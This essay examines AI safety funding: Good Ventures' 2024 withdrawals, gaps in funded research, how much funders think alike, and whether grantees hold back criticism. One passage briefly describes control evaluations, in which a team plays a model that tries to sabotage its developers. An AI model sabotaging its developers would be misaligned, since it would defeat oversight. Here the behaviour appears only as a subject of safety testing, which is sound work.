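In that post, Lightcone claimed that many of its former institutional funders still considered it cost-effective and had stopped or reduced their grants because of political or institutional constraints. There is some support for this. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the goals his team funds. Lightcone chose which opinions to reprint, but it also included one from a critic who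 advised against donating.

The effect on right-of-centre AI policy work is less clear. Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors and that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for it. He thought good projects were scarce, because years of searching had turned up only a few that met his team's standard. Habryka replied that earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures meant Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do this work.

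Both could be right, because if conservative founders expect a refusal and don't apply, a grantmaker who is sincerely looking for them will find few good proposals. The published grants don't settle the question. Open Philanthropy supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union in 2021, so it was not averse to conservative groups in general, but that grant came before the change and had nothing to do with AI.

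### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy added an update under Berger's original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy (research on the largest questions about humanity's future). Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change in practice, because it was by then doing more with other donors. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) shows how that could work. Forethought's planned research included how to improve the character of AI models. It reported that both Coefficient Giving and Longview had evaluated it and were recommending it to donors in their networks.

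The update gave no reason for the change and didn't mention the rationality community. Even a review from one of the favoured areas, *Digital minds in 2025*, was cautious, saying only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. That November, Coefficient Giving still cited some conservative groups as an example of what Good Ventures opted not to fund.

### A small sum and a wide signal

The sum itself was modest. Five per cent of Good Ventures' roughly $600m a year would be $30m, spread over animals, AI and everything else. Moskovitz said that digital minds didn't need much money at that stage. Losing part of the $30m would have been a setback, but the field's funding was growing and other donors could replace the money, which they did to some extent.

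The announcement probably had a larger effect by changing what people expected. Before the change, according to Habryka, Good Ventures turned down almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. An outsider could therefore read a refusal from Open Philanthropy as a judgement on the project. Afterwards a refusal might mean only that Good Ventures would not pay, so Open Philanthropy's decisions were less useful to other donors who relied on them to judge quality. Habryka predicted that most of Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a good part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the change was "non-trivial" but thought calling it "huge" was a matter of judgement.

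The lack of a list made this worse. Moskovitz wrote that he was withholding details because people used any extra information to attack him, and the length and tone of the thread help explain why he felt that way. But donors who might have filled the funding gaps could not identify them, as one small donor complained at the time. Applicants planning a conservative think tank on AI, or a project with ties to the rationality community, had to guess what was ineligible for funding, and the safest choice was to avoid anything that might be. Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's word, that his decisions had caused a chilling effect he hadn't intended.

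Good Ventures' promise to enter no new causes by default is the hardest part to assess, because no existing grantee lost money from it. Its effects would be projects that nobody started between June 2024 and October 2025, which don't appear in grant databases or in threads about lost funding. Someone could look for them by asking people who considered founding a group in one of these areas what they did instead, and whether they knew about the promise when they decided.

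## Finding the research and the organisations that go unfunded

A grant database lists the work that funders chose. To see what they passed over, somebody has to make a second list, of work they could have chosen, and compare the two. The comparison has four steps:

1. List the research agendas, meaning lines of work that each have their own view of the problem and of how to solve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a good place to start because it comes with a spreadsheet of agendas and papers.
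2. Match grants to agendas, using the funders' own lists or Manifund's *Trace*. This means reading the descriptions, since a grant called "general support" could be for anything.
3. Ask people who don't depend on the funder what they think is worth doing, and compare their answers with the grants. They might be academics in neighbouring subjects or staff at a government institute.
4. Work out why each gap exists.

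Coefficient Giving paid for Arb's review, so even this list of agendas isn't fully independent of the largest funder. A list compiled from papers will also miss any agenda that never received enough funding to produce a paper.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. A gap can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence that would point to it | What would help |
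|---|---|---|
| The donor's taste | The funder says so, or pays for similar work but not this | A donor with other tastes |
| Weak proposals | Funders with different tastes turn the applicants down for similar reasons | Training, planning grants, better founders |
| Too few grantmaking staff | Slow or missing replies, and more grants once the funder hires | More grantmakers |
| A sound judgement that the work isn't promising | Outsiders look at the work and agree | Nothing |

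A research agenda may be unfunded for good reason, because most ideas in a young field will fail and a funder that paid for all of them would waste its money. Some agendas also look underfunded only because they need little money. A mathematician may need little beyond a salary, while someone testing large models needs a lot of computing power.

### The 2024 count

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, is a quick version of the second step, based on a few hours spent sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants. Technical safety grants had come to $28m so far that year, and 68% of that was for evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks.

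Excluding evaluations, technical grants fell from $62.1m in 2022 to $43.4m in 2023 and a projected $10.8m in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The author worried that the field would know exactly when dangerous systems had arrived but have no way to make them safe.

The author sorted most grants by title alone and warned of errors, but even if the author had mistakenly counted $10m of other research as evaluations, the fall would still be about two thirds. The $28m includes only grants that Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI, so it leaves out some of its work on training people for the field, which was filed under another heading. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and training at $168m, six times as much.

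Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, responded to a similar complaint from someone else. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two, and said the organisation had struggled to hire people with the right skills. He also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start. These are two of the table's explanations, and they are hard to separate because an overstretched team will not find many projects or give applicants the feedback they need to write better proposals.

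### What Coefficient did next

Favaloro's team grew and in 2025 published a call for technical proposals. The guide to it, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, lists 21 research areas and marks seven as favourites. One favourite is control evaluations, in which one team plays a model trying to sabotage its developers and another team tries to stop it. A dagger marks three areas that have a "high bar": more transparent model architectures, conceptual clarity about the risks, and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence. The guide encourages anyone with ideas in several areas to avoid these three.

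Few funders state their preferences so openly, and applicants presumably found this useful. But it also makes some of the evidence harder to interpret, since a lack of conceptual proposals might only mean that researchers had followed the advice.

Spending rose quickly. In August 2026 alone Coefficient Giving committed $352m to this work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and it expected to pass $1bn for the year. (It reports biosecurity separately, which suggests that the $1bn may be for AI alone after all. Some of these commitments run for two or three years, so they needn't match what Coefficient pays out in 2026.)

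If a shortage of good projects had been the main constraint in 2024, a sixfold increase in two years would have been difficult without a steep fall in quality. The growth therefore supports the staffing explanation, but other changes at Coefficient may also have contributed. It came to expect powerful AI sooner and urged grantees to ask for more. It also made approval easier, so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and a funder that scrutinises proposals less will find more of them fundable.

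The biggest new grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory that AI systems help to develop. Coefficient pledged it $160m in July 2026, the month after it was founded, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which works on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is firm and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It is nearly six times the 2024 count's total of $28m for all technical research.

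Project Tailwind followed in September. Coefficient Giving had already argued in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most gaps persist because nobody sends funders a promising application. Its examples included software to detect attempts to steal a model's weights, tools for monitoring dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory, and ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Its remedy was "active grantmaking", in which staff define a project, headhunt a founder and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time than reading applications, and Coefficient's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes a similar point about the whole field. Both posts were job advertisements, so Coefficient had reason to stress the shortage of staff.

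Tailwind does the same thing in public, with scouts, pitch days and a bounty for referring a founder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, grants run from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200m for a large organisation, and founders can pitch ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list. This could do a lot to fill gaps caused by a lack of founders, but not much to fill those caused by the donor's taste, since Coefficient still decides who gets funded.

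### Conceptual and mathematical research

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of questions such as what makes something an agent and how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Its supporters think experiments on today's models will not settle such questions. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, makes this argument for its theory track, which includes agent foundations. But theorists are a minority. One guess, in a guide for applicants to such programmes, is that more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work.

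The 2025 daggers suggest that the funder's taste or judgement was at least part of the reason. They didn't apply to all theory, since the theoretical study of what neural networks tend to learn had none. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, also includes one to the University of Texas at Austin for work on safety and computational complexity, the mathematical study of how difficult problems are to compute.

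Mathematical work on alignment has had funding since Resolution's grant. Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient agreed to fund 12 days after first talking to him, will also encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Funders with other incentives have reached a similar view. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. OpenAI put about £5.6m into the project's fund of over £27m. Its explanation, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, argues that if the leading methods stop working as models improve, the field will need foundational and conceptual work that doesn't share their assumptions.

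These grants are better evidence about funding for mathematics in general than for agent foundations. Other mathematicians can check a complexity theorist's proof, but some conceptual work consists of deciding what the theorem should be about, and a grantmaker may find it hard to judge whether that work is good. A "high bar" is a reasonable response to that difficulty, but a funder that failed to recognise good conceptual work would also set one, and the published grants don't show which explanation is right. Someone could test this by showing past proposals, with the names removed, to theorists outside the field and asking which they would have funded.

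Much of the new money for theory also depends on one team's judgement. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, so it may hire theorists away from smaller groups with different ideas, though it has a small budget for regranting to outside alignment researchers.

### Political advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. CAIP ran out of money and stopped work in 2025. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced a dozen good ideas, but hardly anyone was drafting them as bills or persuading legislators to pass them.

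He published the rejections CAIP had received, which applicants rarely do. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills, and called its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. It also said it set an "especially high bar" for groups with CAIP's legal status. Such groups can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible in the US, and Open Philanthropy said money for them was scarce. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work and that Longview's donors had more promising policy projects than they could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Macroscopic and SFF also declined.

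The five refusals were not entirely separate findings that CAIP was weak, because one of SFF's recommenders wrote of "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The funders also disagreed about what was wrong. Open Philanthropy questioned CAIP's political ability, while a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity. The refusals don't show that funders reject advocacy altogether, since Open Philanthropy said that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

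Green-Lowe's broader complaint was that no funder could show him a score. He wanted written criteria with points attached, like those he had used for years to judge applications for homelessness services. He also blamed the research backgrounds of grantmaking staff. One grantmaker objected that advocates would game any target, for instance by booking many pointless meetings with congressional staff. That is a fair worry about deciding grants by score, but scores would help a great deal in finding gaps, because they would show whether CAIP lost on its legal status, its record or its message.

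The ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it looks, because nobody knows what the right ratio is and a head count gives a new graduate the same weight as a veteran lobbyist. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a similar estimate for US AI safety, about 3.6 to one. It adds that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, even though people are convinced through repetition. The same essay reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. This is better evidence of an imbalance, but it doesn't show that more advocates would change any laws.

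Coefficient accepts part of the criticism. Its list of gaps includes advocacy in countries the field has neglected, and it has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The donors account for some of the remaining gap, because Good Ventures withdrew from funding some right-of-centre advocacy in 2024.

### Small and new projects

A grantmaker with limited time can spend it on one $20m proposal or on a hundred proposals for $200,000. Coefficient Giving has moved towards large proposals. It made most of its grants above $20m for catastrophic risks in 2026, and it expects to keep refusing good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It doesn't promise to answer everyone who submits an idea to Tailwind.

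This leaves few funders for mid-sized grants. Tailwind's smallest grants are $200,000, which was the top of the Long-Term Future Fund's usual range before that fund began to close. BlueDot's grants are mostly far smaller. A year's salary for an independent researcher falls between the two, so applicants who need one depend mainly on the few other funders that take general applications. Manifund, which makes some grants through regrantors, reports that it can turn grants around in days.

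To estimate how much good work the field loses this way, someone could start with the proposals on Manifund, including some that nobody funded. Catalyze Impact, which helps people start safety organisations, also publishes its founders' plans and what they would do with more money. Anyone could return to these pitches after two years, see which projects had ended, and ask specialists whether those projects mattered.

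Warnings of closure are less reliable evidence. In 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. A former participant replied that it would be a terrible idea to close a training programme with an excellent five-year record. The camp was still offering projects in 2026.

### Whether other channels fill the gaps

Fellowships could correct the funders' choices by training people in neglected subjects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg, who had been applying for jobs in the field, sorted the projects and mentors of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn and a sign of which agenda senior researchers are following.

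That second point is a reason to expect fellowships to repeat the funding pattern. Mentors tend to offer projects from work they already do, and most of that work is already funded. Organisers can try to counter this. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant among its projects and to support mentors in AI governance, and it now also has the theory track. Advocacy has had less help. One observer counted more than ten fellowships for researchers and none for advocates, though the organiser of a fellowship for advocates replied that it had just finished its first round.

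SFF is the other obvious candidate, because its process leaves room for minority views. According to an outside breakdown of its 2025 grants, based on the websites of all 89 recipients, about $29.4m of $34.2m went to AI and $2.6m to biosecurity. The rest went to subjects including longevity, fertility and forecasting. The person who compiled the breakdown thought that SFF used to fund a wider range of causes, including work on nuclear war, so it seems to have moved towards AI as the field's other funding has grown.

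SFF does help by giving smaller amounts. Its average recipient got about $385,000, just over a fifth of Coefficient's average grant that year. It is unclear whether SFF also funds different research, because the breakdown puts all AI work in one category. Sorting those 89 recipients by research agenda, and checking how many also received money from Coefficient, would take a few days with Trace.

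## Checking whether the funders think alike

Ten funders may be little better than one if they all learned the subject from the same people. Suppose each funder has an even chance of wrongly refusing a good project. The chance that all ten refuse it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, if they judge it independently, but one in two if they share one view.

Real funders probably fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two funders' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average judgement of *n* funders is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten funders are as reliable as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more funders can never raise that number above two. So the HHI could fall a long way without funders' opinions becoming much more varied.

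Shared mistakes may also last longer in this field than in others. Campos and Schiff point out that catastrophes are too rare for grantmakers to learn from them which grants helped. Grantmakers rely on indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs depends on what they already expect AI to do.

### Signs of a shared outlook

Overlap in grantees is the easiest sign of similar thinking to count, but it is also easy to misread. If two funders each picked 10% of applicants at random, they would agree on 82% of them, because both would reject most applicants. Joint acceptances are more informative. By chance, both would fund 1% of applicants, so if the true figure were 5%, the correlation between their decisions would be about 0.44. Some of that correlation would come from both funders recognizing the same good projects. But it would understate how alike they think if one funder tended to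 leave projects to the other.

Staff who move between funders take their contacts and habits with them, and the profession is small. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation in 2026 guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Oliver Habryka worked on SFF before he announced Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's S-process.

Grantmakers' choice of references also matters. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described its rule as definite recusal for romantic partners, probable recusal for close friends, and usually just disclosure for other relationships. Two researchers who often write papers together could therefore advise on each other's grants. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand the work tend to know each other.

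People who state similar beliefs about timelines and risk may be repeating each other. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, posting as lukeprog, wrote that since 2010 his own view has been that superintelligence built in a world much like today's would probably kill everybody or leave people with hardly any power. He becomes more agnostic once he gives weight to other people's opinions. A survey of grantmakers should ask for their views both before and after they weigh other people's opinions, since agreement that appears only afterwards comes from deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in the field to set other people's opinions aside, and found them more divided than outsiders tend to infer.

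### The 2025 staff census

The evidence about staff backgrounds is better. In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, whose lobbying group CAIP had just run out of money, looked up the people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He used their LinkedIn profiles and the biographies on their employers' websites.

He found nobody on these teams who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One person had spent a decade as a development officer, probably raising money, and three had worked at mainstream nonprofits for a few years. Longview employed Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but he was not on its AI team.

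Green-Lowe weighted people by their political experience. Someone with several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a position, counted as one advocate. A borderline case counted as half an advocate, and someone with incidental experience, about a year, counted as 15% of one. He found one clear case, five borderline cases and ten people with incidental experience, for a total of 5 advocates (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). He also counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, or 3.8 for each advocate.

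The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on the weights. If all five borderline cases count as advocates and not as researchers, it falls to 2.2. If only the clear cases on each side count, it is 15. Researchers outnumber advocates in every version, but the categories also bias the result. Green-Lowe counted some recent graduates as researchers and did not count research on AI policy as political experience. He included jobs that Longview had not yet filled and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, who strongly influence where its money goes. A public profile can also omit relevant work.

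All five funders had turned CAIP down, so Green-Lowe had a reason to look for faults in their staff. But he sent them a draft a week before publishing, and several corrected errors.

The census is good evidence that the teams had similar backgrounds in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that this biased their grants. Green-Lowe argued that people understand and like work that resembles their own, which would explain why the field had about three governance researchers for every advocate. But a funder that already thought research mattered more than advocacy would also hire researchers to judge it. Open Philanthropy had hired a political expert in April 2025, and Longview was advertising for a policy specialist. Comparing their grants before and after such hires would help separate the two explanations.

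Green-Lowe wanted many more hires like these. One grantmaker warned him that complaining in public might put off the people he wanted funders to recruit. Open Philanthropy had already written in 2016 that its approach risked leaving many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

### How a shared outlook decides what counts as safety

A shared background can also determine which problems people regard as part of the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups took their ideas from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future)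 and the study of existential risk.

The study covers four places where the community forms: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and then takes a job building language models, with the same community shaping each decision. A grantmaker who had followed that path might never have worked closely with anyone who started from different premises.

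The separation from universities also has a practical cause. Campos and Schiff explain that the field began without degree courses or established credentials, so funders paid for their own courses, forums and training programmes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers avoided some of academia's problems this way but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Ahmed and her co-authors describe a culture without comparing funders' decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn of a possible monoculture, and proposes requiring researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. This would help expose bad arguments, but it wouldn't fund researchers with different agendas.

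The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, criticised the agenda more directly in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They called the prevailing technical programme inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also described the field as a "near-monoculture", a criticism that Campos and Schiff trace partly to the influence of the rationality community.

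Much of this dispute is about definitions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as safety research. That would include work on biased algorithms, privacy and private concentrations of power, which people in the field often treat as marginal. The division also appears in collaborations. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camps.

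There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction from AI, told Albergotti for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that preventing extinction and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Nelson replied that the term had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it.

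A funder with a narrow remit isn't necessarily biased, any more than a malaria charity is biased against cancer research. Lazar and Nelson's criticism is harder to dismiss where it concerns catastrophes. If the behaviour of companies and governments could partly cause one, a portfolio of purely technical projects would miss some of the causes. Funders accept this to a degree, since they pay for policy work. Some safety researchers have gone further. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger of Cambridge, extends safety research in the direction Lazar and Nelson wanted. A reader could check with Trace whether the large funders have paid for any such research.

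*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism to the field's origins and links its ideas to eugenics. Even if that history is right, a grantmaker can't use it to judge whether a particular test for deceptive models works. The paper's other complaint, that companies write their safety frameworks without consulting the public, is more relevant to who sets priorities.

### Rao's criticism and the charge of an ideological bloc

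Disagreement over timelines would not reassure the writer Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends in the rationality community for many years. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) argues that its members are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. They might debate whether a risk is 60% or 80%, but not which futures matter or who is entitled to set priorities.

The best reply to Rao is that the field has changed its model before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, expected AI to improve suddenly and thought alignment would be extremely difficult. Campos and Schiff describe how, from 2015, people who expected more gradual progress and preferred experiments took over much of the institute's influence. Muehlhauser also doubts the model, attributing his difference with Yudkowsky to how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody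 understands yet. This is a better reply to Rao's claim about premises than to his claim about who sets priorities, because the newer view spread with money from Open Philanthropy, whose staff were choosing the grants.

The political charge is cruder. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the Trump administration targeted effective altruism in September 2026. The next month, Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION*, a Stanford Review article, that effective altruists had used political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI.

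The funders accused of acting as a bloc disagree about the policy they are supposed to be coordinating. According to Campos and Schiff, some people in the sector want to pause advanced AI, while others want to develop language models until these can automate safety research. They also disagree about whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm. Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI is still controversial. Critics say it sped up AI, and defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. These disagreements are a better reply to the accusation than the one critics of the administration gave Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. They said the attacks distract from the public's growing concern about AI, which may be true even if funders do act as a bloc.

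All five funders turned down CAIP, though a bloc intent on slowing AI would have had good reason to rescue it. This doesn't rule out coordination on particular campaigns, and several funders do support policy groups with similar aims.

From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. Membership is hard to establish, however. For instance, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. Counting the grantees who had no earlier grant, fellowship or job from the same network would be more useful. Even that count would need careful interpretation, because a funder that trains newcomers will naturally fund some of them later.

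### How far the funders' differences reach their grants

Jaan Tallinn favours direct restrictions on AI. His priorities include off-switches, liability laws, speed limits and committees that can veto AI projects. But SFF's grants also depend on its recommenders' judgement, and SFF declined to fund CAIP, which lobbied for safety laws. One recommender told CAIP that there were more excellent US policy groups than SFF could fund, so CAIP may have lost to groups that Tallinn would also have liked.

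Macroscopic's interest in the welfare of AI systems has had a clearer effect. Macroscopic helped pay for research on digital minds after Good Ventures left the area. Its interest in cooperation between AI systems is also unusual among the large funders.

Schmidt Sciences differs mainly in whom it funds. It put $10m into 27 grants, mostly to academics, under a programme for foundational AI safety research. It also funds work that makes AI more capable, which some other funders would see as adding to the danger. Even so, FAR.AI lists Schmidt, Coefficient and Tallinn's fund among its main supporters, so one research group can appeal to all three.

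By Manifund's figures, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt together provided less than 14% of the field's funding in 2025, and their share should be smaller in 2026. Even if they made no grants that Coefficient would have made, most of the funding would be unaffected.

Disagreement inside Coefficient could therefore matter more than disagreement between funders. Muehlhauser wrote that its AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and that they had never decided by majority vote. The effect of such disagreements on grants depends on the decision rule. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, but it averaged their scores, which ran from −5 to +5. A project with scores of 5, 1 and 1 would average 2.3, below the 2.9 threshold the fund used at one point. SFF's process could fund the same project because one person strongly favored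 it. Coefficient's lighter approval process should also help unusual projects, although everyone who signs off works for the same employer and follows the same overall strategy.

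## Testing whether grantees hold back criticism

Grantees who agree with their funder look much the same from outside as grantees who are afraid to disagree. Suppose 10 of a funder's 100 grantees publish serious criticism of it. Those 10 may be the only grantees with serious criticism, or 40 may have some and 30 of them keep quiet. Counting published criticism can't distinguish the two cases, because nobody keeps a record of what people decided not to write.

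The people who do criticize funders publicly are an unusual sample. Oliver Habryka and Jason Green-Lowe published detailed complaints about funders that had already turned them down, so they had less to lose than most grantees. Other critics hide their names or leave out details, which makes their claims hard to check. For example, one forum user complained about how Open Philanthropy had treated a project that also had money from SFF, but wouldn't name the project for fear of harming its chances with Open Philanthropy. The user later admitted to having partly misunderstood what happened.

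Another commenter noticed that nobody seemed to have asked why Open Philanthropy gave $70m to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of $55bn. People may have been holding back criticism, or they may not have been curious.

### Punishment, fear and selection

Funding can reduce criticism through punishment, fear or selection. A funder punishes critics if it refuses or shrinks their grants because of their criticism. Fear can lead grantees to hold back criticism even if the funder would never have minded it. A funder can also select people who already agree with it, who have little criticism to hold back and may feel free to speak. Only fear is a chilling effect in the strict sense, but all three leave a field with fewer critics, and selection can do this without changing anyone's mind.

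The remedy depends on whether grantmakers punish critics, researchers keep quiet for fear of punishment, or grantmakers select people who already agree with them. A rule against retaliation could stop punishment, but it wouldn't reassure a researcher who doubts that grantmakers will follow it. Neither the rule nor reassurance would help with selection, which calls for funders with other views.

### Testimony that people hold back

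The most direct public account comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying existential risks were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They described the paper's publication in a forum post of the same name. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. They wrote that some readers tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others agreed with the paper but asked not to be named.

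Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified, and several funders replied that it wasn't. One grantmaker wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions, and another commenter said that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds offered to pay for critiques of popular ideas in effective altruism. A commenter about to join Open Philanthropy pointed out that its grants database had no entry for the Cambridge institute, so there was no grant to cut.

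One of the two authors largely accepted this. The scholars' arguments had not convinced this author, whose own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. The author thought the harm came from intermediaries who influenced junior researchers' jobs and funding and acted as though Open Philanthropy would retaliate. The episode is therefore good evidence that people feared punishment but hardly any evidence that it happened. It also suggests that a funder's tolerance of criticism may not help a junior researcher whose boss doesn't believe in it.

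Some of the resistance may have been about the paper's quality. One reader thought it covered too much and asserted things it should have argued for. The same reader thought people who consistently argue badly should eventually lose funding, which is reasonable if grantmakers can recognise a bad argument. Another commenter worried that grantmakers would end up judging research by how far it agreed with their own conclusions. Cremer and Kemp observed that reviewers who identified strongly with effective altruism reacted most negatively. But they had only about 20 reviewers, and the most negative ones may also have known the subject best.

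Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, gives a milder first-hand account. He wrote in 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This shows that at least some organisations consider the funder before they settle their plans, but not that they dropped a good plan or withheld a criticism. Most businesses ask the same thing about their biggest customer. Lewars also works largely on global health, so the meetings may not have been about AI. He was arguing for more large grantmakers, and acknowledged a conflict of interest because he runs an advisory firm and a small fund.

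In 2024, during the argument over Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and that he would try to mitigate it. He was relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, which he trusted more than his own impression because he didn't work in their office. His admission therefore adds little to Habryka's testimony, and it was about the grantmaker's employees, not its grantees. If he was right, though, the people who recommend grants were being careful about what the donor might dislike.

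About ten people, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote *Doing EA Better* (2023), a critique of effective altruism of more than 20,000 words. They withheld their names, partly because they feared never getting funding again. Most either had insecure work that depended on grants or were living on savings while applying for grants. Their account of this fear is first-hand, but nobody can check who they are.

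They distinguish "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a project 12% higher, from "deep" ones that attack basic assumptions or prominent people. They think the movement welcomes shallow critiques and resists deep ones. They infer that deep critics are less likely to get grants, citing the kinds of projects that succeed, the similar backgrounds of grantmakers, and stories of soft censorship. One of those stories is Cremer and Kemp's, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

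Their best example comes from outside AI. In 2022 someone entered a contest for criticisms of effective altruism with an essay warning about conflicts of interest with cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed soon afterwards. A signed essay might not have changed anybody's mind, but the case shows the kind of warning a movement could lose if people are nervous about criticising a donor.

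### Evidence that critics are safe

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk. This is the best evidence against a strict loyalty test. But he didn't say how many such people had applied and been rejected, or how many had disagreed in public.

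A colleague of Muehlhauser's also collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample, and removed two journalists from the list because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication. He also thought that grantees criticised the companies too rarely. Criticising OpenAI may take some courage, since Open Philanthropy once made it a large grant. Still, someone willing to do so in public might hesitate to criticise whoever pays their salary.

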